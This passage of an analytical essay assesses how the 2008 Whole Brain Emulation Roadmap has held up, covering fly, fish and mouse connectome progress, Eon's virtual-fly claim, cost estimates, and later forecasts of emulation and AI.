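The male map also shows how slow scanning still is. According to UKRI's *World-first map of a male fly brain a win for neuroscience*, the team cut the nervous system into 66 pieces and imaged them for a year with seven block-shaving electron microscopes. The whole sample was about 0.054 cubic millimetres. At that rate, one machine would need about 1,300 years to scan ten cubic millimetres, compared with the 2,000 years that Sandberg and Bostrom's figures implied for 2008. The comparison is rough, because finer images take longer and microscopes with many beams are faster. Still, most of the progress with this kind of machine has come from running several for longer and from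 better neuron-tracing software.

Shiu and colleagues turned the female map into a working model with more than 127,400 neurons. The simulated neurons are the simple spiking units of level 4. The number of synapses between two neurons sets the strength of their connection, and the predicted neurotransmitter determines whether it excites or inhibits. The model has one adjustable number, which scales every synapse. The team set it so that when the sugar-sensing neurons fired 100 times a second, a neuron that extends the fly's mouthparts fired at about 80 per cent of its maximum rate.

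The team then compared 164 of the model's predictions with experiments, some of which silenced or activated particular neurons in real flies, and 91 per cent were correct. That is a strong result for a model with one free parameter. However, the tests mainly covered feeding and antennal grooming, two of the best-understood circuits in the fly, and the team had used feeding to set the parameter.

The model falls well short of criterion 3 because no neuron fires until the experimenter applies a stimulus. Its synapses never change, so it also lacks a feature of level 4 modelling and can't be used for the roadmap's test of whether an emulation retains an animal's training.

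### The claim to have uploaded a fly

In March 2026 Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly that walks to food, stops to groom and eats. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reported that the company claimed to have connected a complete brain emulation to a body. Eon's chief executive, Michael Andregg, appeared to confirm on X that the company had uploaded a fly.

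The company's technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), claims much less. The engineers joined Shiu's brain model to an existing simulated body. Touching sugar activates the model's taste neurons, and virtual dust activates touch neurons in the antennae. A real fly has more than 1,000 neurons that carry commands from brain to body. Every 15 milliseconds, the program reads a handful of their counterparts in the model and uses them to set speed, turning, grooming or feeding. The engineers chose these mappings by hand. Separate controllers, already trained to imitate real flies, move the legs. The engineers also ran a model of the visual system, but they called its activity somewhat "decorative" because it had little effect on behaviour.

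Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* argues that such a body can make a bad brain model look accurate, because its controllers would turn even random signals into what looks like a walking fly. A convincing emulation would have to reproduce the activity inside a fly's brain, and an upload would also need the memories or synaptic strengths of an individual fly.

This criticism is right about walking but weaker for feeding and grooming, because Shiu's team had already compared the model's responses to sugar and antennal touch with those of real flies. But they did that without a body, so the video adds little evidence about the brain model. Running the same body with scrambled wiring would have shown how much the map contributes, but Eon's account includes no such test. *Fruit fly brain AI is real* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that after the male map came out, hobbyists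 connected simulations of it to the game *Doom* and to Bitcoin trading. A fly has no neurons for trading Bitcoin, so the people who connected the outputs must have decided what they meant.

Eon's fly and BAAIWorm are partial examples of Sandberg and Bostrom's "organism simulation" milestone, which combines neural control, a body and an environment without copying an individual animal. Sandberg and Bostrom said that such a simulation wouldn't be a true emulation.

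### Fish, mouse and human tissue

A zebrafish larva is transparent, so researchers can film activity across most of its brain. In 2026, Google Research and its partners finished a draft wiring diagram of an entire larval brain, the first for any vertebrate. They had previously recorded about 70,000 neurons in the same fish for two hours while it responded to moving patterns, flashes and other visual stimuli. According to Janelia's *Fish Fire&Wire*, they can now link this activity directly to the wiring.

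The recording takes about one reading a second, but some zebrafish neurons fire 40 to 50 times a second. Sensors that respond to voltage can catch individual spikes. One team has used them to record 25,000 to 33,000 neurons at over 200 readings a second, but has presented data from only one fish.

The largest detailed maps of mouse and human brain tissue each cover a cubic millimetre, far less than a whole brain. The mouse map, of visual cortex, contains about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. People have corrected only a small fraction of its tracing. The team that made it also recorded the activity of about 75,000 neurons over nearly 20 hours. The human map, of temporal cortex, contains about 16,000 neurons, and people have fully corrected 104 of them.

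Simulations are much larger than the maps. In November 2025 the Allen Institute and Japanese collaborators announced a simulation of the whole mouse cortex on the supercomputer Fugaku, with almost ten million neurons and 26 billion synapses. Other groups have run highly simplified networks approaching the size of a human brain. These projects generate most of their wiring from statistics about the species, so they demonstrate that the hardware can run simulations of this size but provide little evidence about whether anyone could copy a particular mouse's brain.

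### What a mouse connectome would cost

In 2023 Wellcome, a British research funder, estimated that imaging a whole mouse brain would cost $200–300 million. Proofreading, in which people correct the computer's tracing of each neuron, would cost another $7–21 billion.

The fly maps show why the second number was so large. FlyWire took 33 person-years of proofreading, and the male map took the equivalent of 44 years of human labour, according to MRC LMB's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system*. At those rates, 70 million mouse neurons would take 16,000 to 19,000 person-years. Mouse neurons are also larger and more complicated than fly neurons.

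Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the cost per neuron has fallen from $16,500 in today's money for the original worm map to about $100 in recent zebrafish projects. At $100 a neuron, a mouse brain would still cost $7 billion, the bottom of Wellcome's range for proofreading. But Zanichelli and colleagues also report that the newest tracing software makes at least ten times fewer errors of some important kinds, which cuts the cost of proofreading a cubic millimetre of mammalian brain to about the cost of imaging it. If that held for a whole mouse brain, the total would be about twice Wellcome's imaging figure, or $400–600 million.

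Nobody has shown that the recent improvement would hold for a whole mouse brain. Januszewski and Jain, who work on brain-mapping software at Google, wrote in September 2026 that even a fly brain takes years of human effort to verify and annotate. The images of a mouse brain would also fill about an exabyte (a billion gigabytes) before compression. A few hundred million dollars is a plausible target for a mouse connectome, but it would cost several billion if the improvement doesn't scale.

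### How much function a scan reveals

Sandberg and Bostrom left open whether researchers could work out what neurons and synapses do from images of their structure. In 2008 they saw no general way to tell neurotransmitters apart by the appearance of the sacs that hold them. Software can now predict the neurotransmitter from electron microscope images of fly synapses, and Shiu's model relies on those predictions.

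Vishwanathan and colleagues found a similar result in zebrafish. They mapped about 3,000 neurons in part of one fish's brainstem and built a simple model from the synapse counts. The model correctly predicted how strongly different groups of neurons respond to eye position, as measured in 20 other fish.

Other models needed information beyond the wiring. Lappalainen and colleagues used the wiring of the fly's visual system to build a network of about 45,000 neurons, but the wiring didn't specify each cell type's electrical properties or the strength of a single synapse. They found these values by training the network to detect motion in film clips. The trained network reproduced known responses of real fly neurons, and it depended heavily on having the right connections. The approach works when researchers know what a circuit is for, but they don't know this for most of a brain.

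The worm provides the strongest evidence against relying on wiring alone, since Randi's team found that its signals often don't follow the wiring. A wiring map can still reduce the number of measurements needed. Only about 0.01 per cent of neuron pairs in a fly's brain share a synapse. Pospisil and colleagues calculate that if unconnected pairs have little direct effect on each other, researchers could measure about 10,000 times fewer interactions. Neuropeptides are a reason to doubt that assumption, because they can carry signals between neurons that don't share a synapse.

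Expansion microscopy may also help. Researchers swell the tissue until an ordinary light microscope can resolve synapses, and label particular proteins at the same time. The labels could provide the information about receptors that electron microscope images lack.

So the milestone of deducing all the relevant functions from a scan remains unmet. The zebrafish data offer the best test yet. Chen (2026) points out in *Connectivity and Dynamics Across an Entire Vertebrate Brain* that testing whether a neuron's connections explain its responses ideally requires both wiring and activity data from the same circuit.

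### Why recording became a capability of its own

Zanichelli and colleagues replace the roadmap's scanning, translation and simulation with recording brain activity, mapping the wiring, and modelling, which includes giving the model a body. Mapping the wiring covers scanning and much of translation, such as tracing neurons and finding synapses. Recording is a new category. Sandberg and Bostrom wanted "functional information" but expected to get it from the scan. They treated recordings from living brains as part of the supporting neuroscience, used to develop and check models.

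The 2008 roadmap omits recording the activity of every neuron, with good reason. If emulation required such a recording, emulating a preserved brain would be impossible, and emulating a living human one probably would be too. The largest recordings in mice cover about one million neurons, roughly one per cent of the brain, and Zanichelli and colleagues think physical limits will keep whole-brain recording in mammals extremely difficult for the foreseeable future.

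They propose getting around this by recording, stimulating and mapping the same small animals, learning the rules that connect structure to function, and then applying those rules to scans of larger brains. Researchers would need recordings to develop the translation step, but not for every brain they wanted to emulate. The 2008 scheme could therefore still work if rules learned in worms, flies and fish also apply to mammals, which nobody knows yet. The original breakdown wrongly treated parameter estimation as one item among twenty, when it requires a whole research programme on living animals.

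### Computing power, money or data

Sandberg and Bostrom expected computing power and funding to be the main constraints. Computing power clearly hasn't been a main constraint for small animals. They calculated that computers in 2008 could already run a fairly simple model of a honey bee's 950,000 neurons, but there is still no bee emulation. A single graphics chip can now simulate an insect's whole nervous system.

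Current hardware could run a simple model of even a mouse brain. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that it would need one to two terabytes of memory, which would fit on four to seven of the largest current chips. Their estimates of the processing power needed vary widely, from 0.1 petaflops in the full report to between 5 and 10 in the web summary, but even 10 petaflops of peak speed costs only about $114,000 at end-2025 AI chip prices. For mammals, they name memory and the connections between chips as the main hardware limits, ahead of processing power. They think the more fundamental problem is a lack of data, especially on wiring and activity from the same animal.

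Sandberg and Bostrom were predicting what would hold back large-scale simulation if the research succeeded, and the research hasn't got that far. A human brain modelled in compartments would still need enormous computing power, and funding does limit work on mapping a mouse brain. But as a guide to the years after 2008, the prediction was wrong about the main obstacle. They also wrote that image processing and interpretation looked like more of a bottleneck than the availability of data, but image processing has since improved enormously and the shortage of data has been the harder problem.

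The difference matters because money solves some shortages more easily than others. Sandberg and Bostrom expected extra funding to scale up scanning and computing fairly easily, but to do less for gaps in neuroscience. More money would solve only part of the data shortage. A well-funded laboratory could record 8,400 worms, but no laboratory can currently record every neuron in a mouse, whatever its budget.

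### What the milestones can't show

The roadmap doesn't date its milestones, so nobody can say whether a complete fly map in 2024 was early or late. For the same reason, the lack of a worm emulation can't count as a missed forecast, however surprising it might have seemed in 2008. The order of the milestones is only a little easier to check. Fly models have overtaken worm models in some respects, but Sandberg and Bostrom had allowed for researchers skipping the worm.

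The 2008 Whole Brain Emulation Roadmap comes closest to a dated forecast for animals when it says that emulations of simple mammals would be possible one to two decades before human ones. It puts human emulation before mid-century, which implies roughly 2030 to 2040 at the latest for simple mammals. This estimate is based on computing requirements, so a laboratory could have enough hardware to emulate a mouse in 2030 and still lack a model of a mouse brain to run on it.

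## Later forecasts that used or tested the approach

The roadmap gave dates for computing but not for scanning or neuroscience. In 2014 Sandberg filled this gap with a Monte Carlo model, which draws a random value for each uncertain quantity, calculates the resulting date, and repeats this many times. The spread of those dates shows how uncertain the forecast is, if the input ranges are reasonable.

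### Adding probabilities to the roadmap

In each run, the program first draws a level of detail from a distribution centred on electrophysiology (level 5), with a standard deviation of one level. The level determines how much computing power the emulation needs. The program then draws a budget between $1 million and $1 billion and a curve for the future price of computing. As in the 2008 calculation, the hardware is ready in the first year that the budget can buy enough computing power.

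Sandberg assumed that work on scanning and on neuroscience, meaning learning to turn a scan into a running model, would start together at a random point in the thirty years after 2014. He expected scanning to take about ten years from that start, give or take ten, because it resembles other large engineering efforts such as sequencing the human genome. He was much less certain how long the neuroscience would take and gave it a standard deviation of thirty years.

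An emulation needs all three, so its date is the latest of them:

T = max(T_hardware, T_scanning, T_neuroscience)

This makes the result later than one might expect from the separate guesses. If three independent capabilities each have an even chance of being ready by 2050, the chance that all three are ready by then is one in eight. The effect is weaker in Sandberg's model, because scanning and neuroscience share a start date and tend to be early or late together.

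Sandberg ran 100,000 scenarios. In those where emulation arrives, the median date is 2064, half the dates fall between 2053 and 2080, and 2.4 per cent fall before 2040. Hardware was the last requirement to arrive in 56 per cent of cases, neuroscience in 35 per cent and scanning in 8 per cent.

Sandberg also used the model to quantify the roadmap's argument that the last capability to mature determines how much warning society gets. He calculated how many emulations $1 million could run when emulation first became possible. If hardware matures last, the number is at most one. If scanning or neuroscience matures last, computers may have been getting cheaper for decades, and in about a quarter of those scenarios $1 million could run billions of emulations. Sandberg wasn't sure how seriously to take such extreme cases.

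### The hardware curve and Hanson's objection

Sandberg modelled the price of computing by fitting an S-shaped curve to historical data from Koh and Magee, so that progress eventually levels off. The program refits the curve to a random resample of the data each time, and the fits differ enormously. For 2100, the 90 per cent interval runs from 1.3 × 10⁹ to 3 × 10⁴⁶ million instructions per second per dollar. The top of that range is physically impossible, because one of Sandberg's footnotes gives a limit of 10⁴⁰ operations per second per kilogram for a computer that stores bits in single atoms, and a dollar would therefore have to buy about three trillion kilograms of computer. Such curves pass the requirement long before 2100, so they have little effect on the median, but they show how loosely the data constrain the forecast.

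Sandberg also tried an older dataset, from the economist William Nordhaus, and a pure exponential with no levelling off.

| Hardware curve | Median date | Middle half of dates | Runs in which hardware never suffices |
|---|---|---|---|
| S-curve, Koh and Magee data | 2064 | 2053–2080 | 20% |
| S-curve, Nordhaus data | 2059 | 2047–2074 | 51% |
| Pure exponential | 2115 | 2101–2129 | None |

The medians exclude every run in which computers never become good enough, and with the Nordhaus data that is more than half of the runs. Including them would leave the Nordhaus row with no median date, so it is not the most optimistic of the three, even though it looks that way.

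Robin Hanson, who had attended the 2007 workshop, objected to this part of the model after reading an earlier version that used the Nordhaus data. The curve made the cost of computing approach a permanent floor by about 2040, which implied a large chance that growing biological brains would always be cheaper than building artificial ones. Hanson could believe that progress would slow, but not that it would stop for good while artificial computing was still so far behind biology. The fixed range of budgets also seemed to imply that the economy would stop growing.

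The exponential version shows that Hanson was right about the "never" scenarios, which come entirely from the floor. But removing the floor makes the median date half a century later, because a single exponential fitted to the whole record follows the long-run average and misses the faster growth after 2000. Sandberg could have fitted recent decades separately, but pointed out that a forecaster who chooses where to split the data can get almost any growth rate.

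Growing budgets would matter less than Hanson's objection implies, at least at first. A budget that grows with the economy at 3 per cent a year takes 78 years to increase tenfold, while the computing a dollar buys has been increasing tenfold every six to eight years. Computing is still getting cheaper, and economic growth would become important only if that stopped.

Sandberg admitted that the model mostly combines "the author's own guesses" and defended it as a transparent way to explore them. That seems fair, since anyone who thinks neuroscience will take longer can change one number and see how the result changes. But "100,000 scenarios" may sound like a lot of evidence to readers, when the program has only sampled from the same few guesses 100,000 times.

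### Grind and insight

Whether anyone can forecast the neuroscience depends on what kind of problem it is. In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) distinguished problems that can be solved with enough work and money, which they called "grind", from problems that need new ideas. Project managers can often estimate grind fairly well, but new ideas are much harder to predict because nobody knows what the missing idea is or who will have it.

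Armstrong and Sotala mainly studied a collection of 95 dated predictions of human-level AI. The experts disagreed by decades, and about a third of their dates fell 16 to 25 years after the prediction, much like non-experts' dates. Armstrong and Sotala blamed the task itself, since people who predict AI get almost no feedback. They expected forecasters to do better if they broke the problem into parts and made predictions that others could test along the way. Many forecasts assumed that AI would follow once computers were fast enough. In their view, the emulation roadmap was one of the few to make a convincing case that sustained routine work would be enough.

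They weren't entirely independent judges, because Armstrong worked at the Future of Humanity Institute and had commented on the roadmap. They promised to analyse the emulation case in a later paper. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) repeated the verdict, but its five case studies were all about other predictions.

The verdict holds up best for mapping the brain's wiring. The fly maps took years of imaging and proofreading, and more money would have produced them sooner. But new ideas have changed even this work. *Building Brains on a Computer* (Schons 2026) describes two of them. One is expansion microscopy, which dates from 2015. The other is PATHFINDER, a Google program that learned what real neurons look like from thousands of verified examples and cuts human proofreading by a factor of about 80. Wellcome's estimate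 for proofreading a mouse brain didn't allow for new ideas like these, so it may be far too high.

Turning a wiring map into a working model has been less a matter of steady work than scanning has. Biologists have had the wiring of the worm C. elegans since 1986, but there is still no emulation of it. Sandberg's own 2014 paper treats this step differently from scanning. He thought nobody could find comparable projects to base an estimate on until they knew what kind of problem it was, and by then the comparison would come too late to help.

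Some of what looks like missing insight may be missing data. More funding could provide much of that data for worms and fish larvae, but not yet for mammals. I would class the roadmap's scanning as grind and much of its translation step as insight, so I think Armstrong and Sotala's verdict is about half right.

Their example of an insight problem was the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. They took its age as a hint that a solution probably wasn't close, and thought any estimate would need very wide error bars. Mathematicians at least knew exactly what they had to prove, whereas nobody could say which ideas AI was missing. The roadmap's translation step resembles AI in this respect, because neuroscientists don't yet know which rules connect a neuron's structure to its function.

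### Brain estimates in AI timelines

AI forecasters have also used estimates of the brain's computing power, but with a different goal. Carlsmith (2020) wrote *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that wanted to know when advanced AI might arrive. Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts, including Sandberg and Hanson, to estimate how much computing power would be enough for a computer to perform tasks as well as a brain does, even if it didn't work the same way.

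Carlsmith's "mechanistic" method is the closest to the roadmap's. It estimates the computing needed to model the brain's parts, but only in as much detail as good performance requires. The "functional" method takes the computing that existing software uses to do the job of one part of the brain, such as the retina, and scales it up to the whole brain. A third method relies on Landauer's principle, under which erasing one bit of information takes at least kT ln 2 of energy, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. At body temperature that is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so a brain running on 20 watts can erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second. This is an upper limit on the computing required if each useful operation in the brain erases at least one bit. Carlsmith also briefly discussed a fourth method, which uses the amount of communication within the brain.

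Carlsmith found a range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOPS plausible for matching the brain's performance. He thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ is enough, and gave less than a 10 per cent chance that more than 10²¹ is needed. The roadmap's figures run from 10¹⁸ for level 4 to 10²⁵ for level 6. The level 6 figure is more than a thousand times the energy limit, but the two are compatible because an emulator has to calculate chemistry that simply happens in a brain, and much of that chemistry may contribute nothing to the brain's performance.

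The change of goal greatly lowers the price of the hardware. At the end-2025 price of AI chips, 10¹⁵ FLOPS costs about $11,000, while the computing power for level 5 emulation costs about $114 billion. If Carlsmith is right, hardware stopped being the obstacle to running human-level AI some time ago.

Carlsmith did not turn this into a date, because someone still has to create the software. Developers create machine learning software by training it, which takes far more computing than running it. One image classifier needs about 10¹⁰ operations to label a picture but took about 10¹⁹ to train. Carlsmith's colleague Ajeya Cotra therefore used the brain estimates as one input to a 2020 forecast of when training various kinds of AI would become feasible.

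Cotra's question still resembles the roadmap's, since both compare the computing required with what people will be able to afford. But an emulation's scan copies what a brain has already learned, while an AI developer has to train a system using computing and data. Computing and data are much easier to get than a method for reading the strength of a synapse from a dead brain, which helps explain why AI has advanced so much faster than emulation.

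### A workshop roadmap for AI itself

Sandberg and Bostrom wrote in 2008 that AI lacked "any clear metric of how far we are from success". A workshop at the University of Tennessee in October 2009 tried to draw up a roadmap for artificial general intelligence, AI with the broad abilities of a person. In *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence*, Adams, Arel and colleagues (2012) report that the group began without a well-defined starting point or an agreed target. They also judged a comprehensive, fine-grained measure of general intelligence "practically impossible".

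"Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence" (2012) took its target from the AI pioneer Nils Nilsson, who had proposed building systems that can learn to do most of the jobs people do for pay. It based the route to that target on child development, from an infant's control of its senses and movements to an adolescent's abstract reasoning. It placed seven test scenarios along the way but didn't say how to get from one to the next, because researchers had so many competing designs that any particular path would have fit only some of them.

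So the 2008 claim was accurate. The workshop participants could break emulation into steps because they all had roughly the same process in mind, while the AGI group could agree only on tests. The order in which children develop skills was also a doubtful guide. As Armstrong and colleagues point out, computers were doing complicated mathematics in the 1950s, while the sensory and motor skills that infants learn first take enormous computing power.

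The missing metric made AI harder to forecast than emulation, but AI still progressed much further in the years that followed.

### Newer dates for emulation

Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025), in *What are memories made of?*, surveyed 312 neuroscientists in 2024. They invited researchers who had published on the physical basis of memory and contributors to a computational neuroscience conference. They asked respondents to give the years by which they were 10, 50 and 90 per cent confident that emulations of different species would exist. The median respondent gave a 50 per cent chance of a worm emulation by 2045, a mouse emulation by 2065 and a human emulation by 2125.

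Only 12 per cent of the memory researchers and 7 per cent of the conference group responded. The invitation mentioned only the neuroscience of memory, which should have limited how many emulation enthusiasts signed up. Respondents also had to pick from a fixed list of years that jumped from 2095 to 2125 and then to 2150, so the date for human emulation is very coarse.

The survey's other answers bear more directly on the roadmap. Respondents gave a median probability of 40 per cent that a well-preserved brain could yield an emulation with the original's long-term memories if scientists had recordings only from other members of the species. With recordings from the same animal before death, the median rose to 62 per cent. When asked how likely it was that anyone could decode at least some memories from a preserved brain, respondents gave answers that clustered around 10 and 75 per cent. Neuroscientists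 seem to disagree about whether the roadmap's basic plan can work at all, which a median date does not show.

In October 2025, the combined prediction of users on the forecasting website Metaculus was that a human brain would first be fully emulated in November 2073 (*When will the human brain first be successfully emulated in full?*, 2019). Schons, who led the 2025 review by Zanichelli and colleagues, expects an accurate model of a fly or fish larva within three to eight years, a mouse in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and a human by the late 2040s for tens of billions.

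| Forecast | Basis | Human emulation | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandberg, 2014 | Model built on the roadmap | 2064 | Middle half 2053–2080 |
| Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues, 2024 survey | Median neuroscientist | 2125 | 10% by 2075, 90% by 2200 |
| Metaculus, October 2025 | 173 forecasters | 2073 | 2042–2207 |
| Schons, 2026 | Costs, trends and interviews | Late 2040s, optimistically | 20 to 50 years |

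These forecasts differ in what they predict. The survey defined an emulation as one that behaves indistinguishably from the brain it copies. Schons expects the first human emulation to be generic, because researchers will combine data from many individuals. On the roadmap's scale, that could meet criterion 4, the full range of human behaviour, but not criterion 5, which requires a particular person's memories and skills. Sandberg's date also depends on emulation being feasible and on a computing budget of no more than $1 billion, with nothing set aside for scanning.

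Only Schons's optimistic case fits the roadmap's forecast of "before mid-century". The neuroscientists also expect about sixty years between emulating a mouse and emulating a human, whereas Sandberg and Bostrom expected one or two decades between simple mammals and humans. Sandberg and Bostrom based their gap on computing requirements, and computing power can grow a thousandfold in about twenty years. If the neuroscientists are right, the rest of the work will scale up much more slowly. The survey didn't ask for their reasons, so it is unclear which step they expect to take so long.

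### AI has overtaken emulation

AI has overtaken emulation, as Sandberg and Bostrom recognised it might. In 2008 Hanson thought emulation was the most likely route to artificial intelligence. By October 2025, the 434 forecasters on Metaculus's question *Will human brain emulation be the first successful route to human-level digital intelligence?* (2016) put the chance at 1 per cent.

Metaculus forecasters may also expect a long wait between AGI and mind uploading. In December 2024, a smaller group of 49 gave a probability of 1.5 per cent on the question *Five years after AGI, will human mind uploading have happened?*, although the range shown on the page was 0.1 to 30 per cent.

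That may be too low if AGI can take over much of the research. It could trace neurons, design experiments and fit models far faster than people do. But Schons doubts that such gains would multiply across a process with dozens of interdependent steps, many of them physical. Chemistry would still limit how fast tissue can be preserved, expanded or sliced, and imaged. Researchers would also want to succeed with mice before they destroyed a human brain. I expect powerful AI to bring emulation forward from the dates in the table, possibly by decades, but not to deliver it straight away.

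This matters for people who hoped that emulation would make AI safer. Schons began studying it partly because AI might share human values more closely if developers could transfer thought and behaviour from human brains, but is now less certain, given how fast AI is developing. An emulation that arrives years after AGI can't help with the decisions people make before it arrives, and a generic emulation couldn't stand in for a particular person whose judgement others trust.

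Using emulations as workers would also be expensive. Schons estimates that even a human brain model made of the simplest neurons would need about 20,000 GPUs and 10 exaflops, 10,000 times the computing that Carlsmith thinks is probably enough to do the same tasks. Sandberg (2016), in *Energetics of the brain and AI*, made a similar point about energy, noting that an AI designed from scratch might work directly with higher-level representations instead of reproducing billions of neural firings. An employer who only wants the work done would choose the AI. The remaining uses for an emulation are those that require a brain, such as studying mental illness, testing theories of consciousness, or trying to preserve a person.
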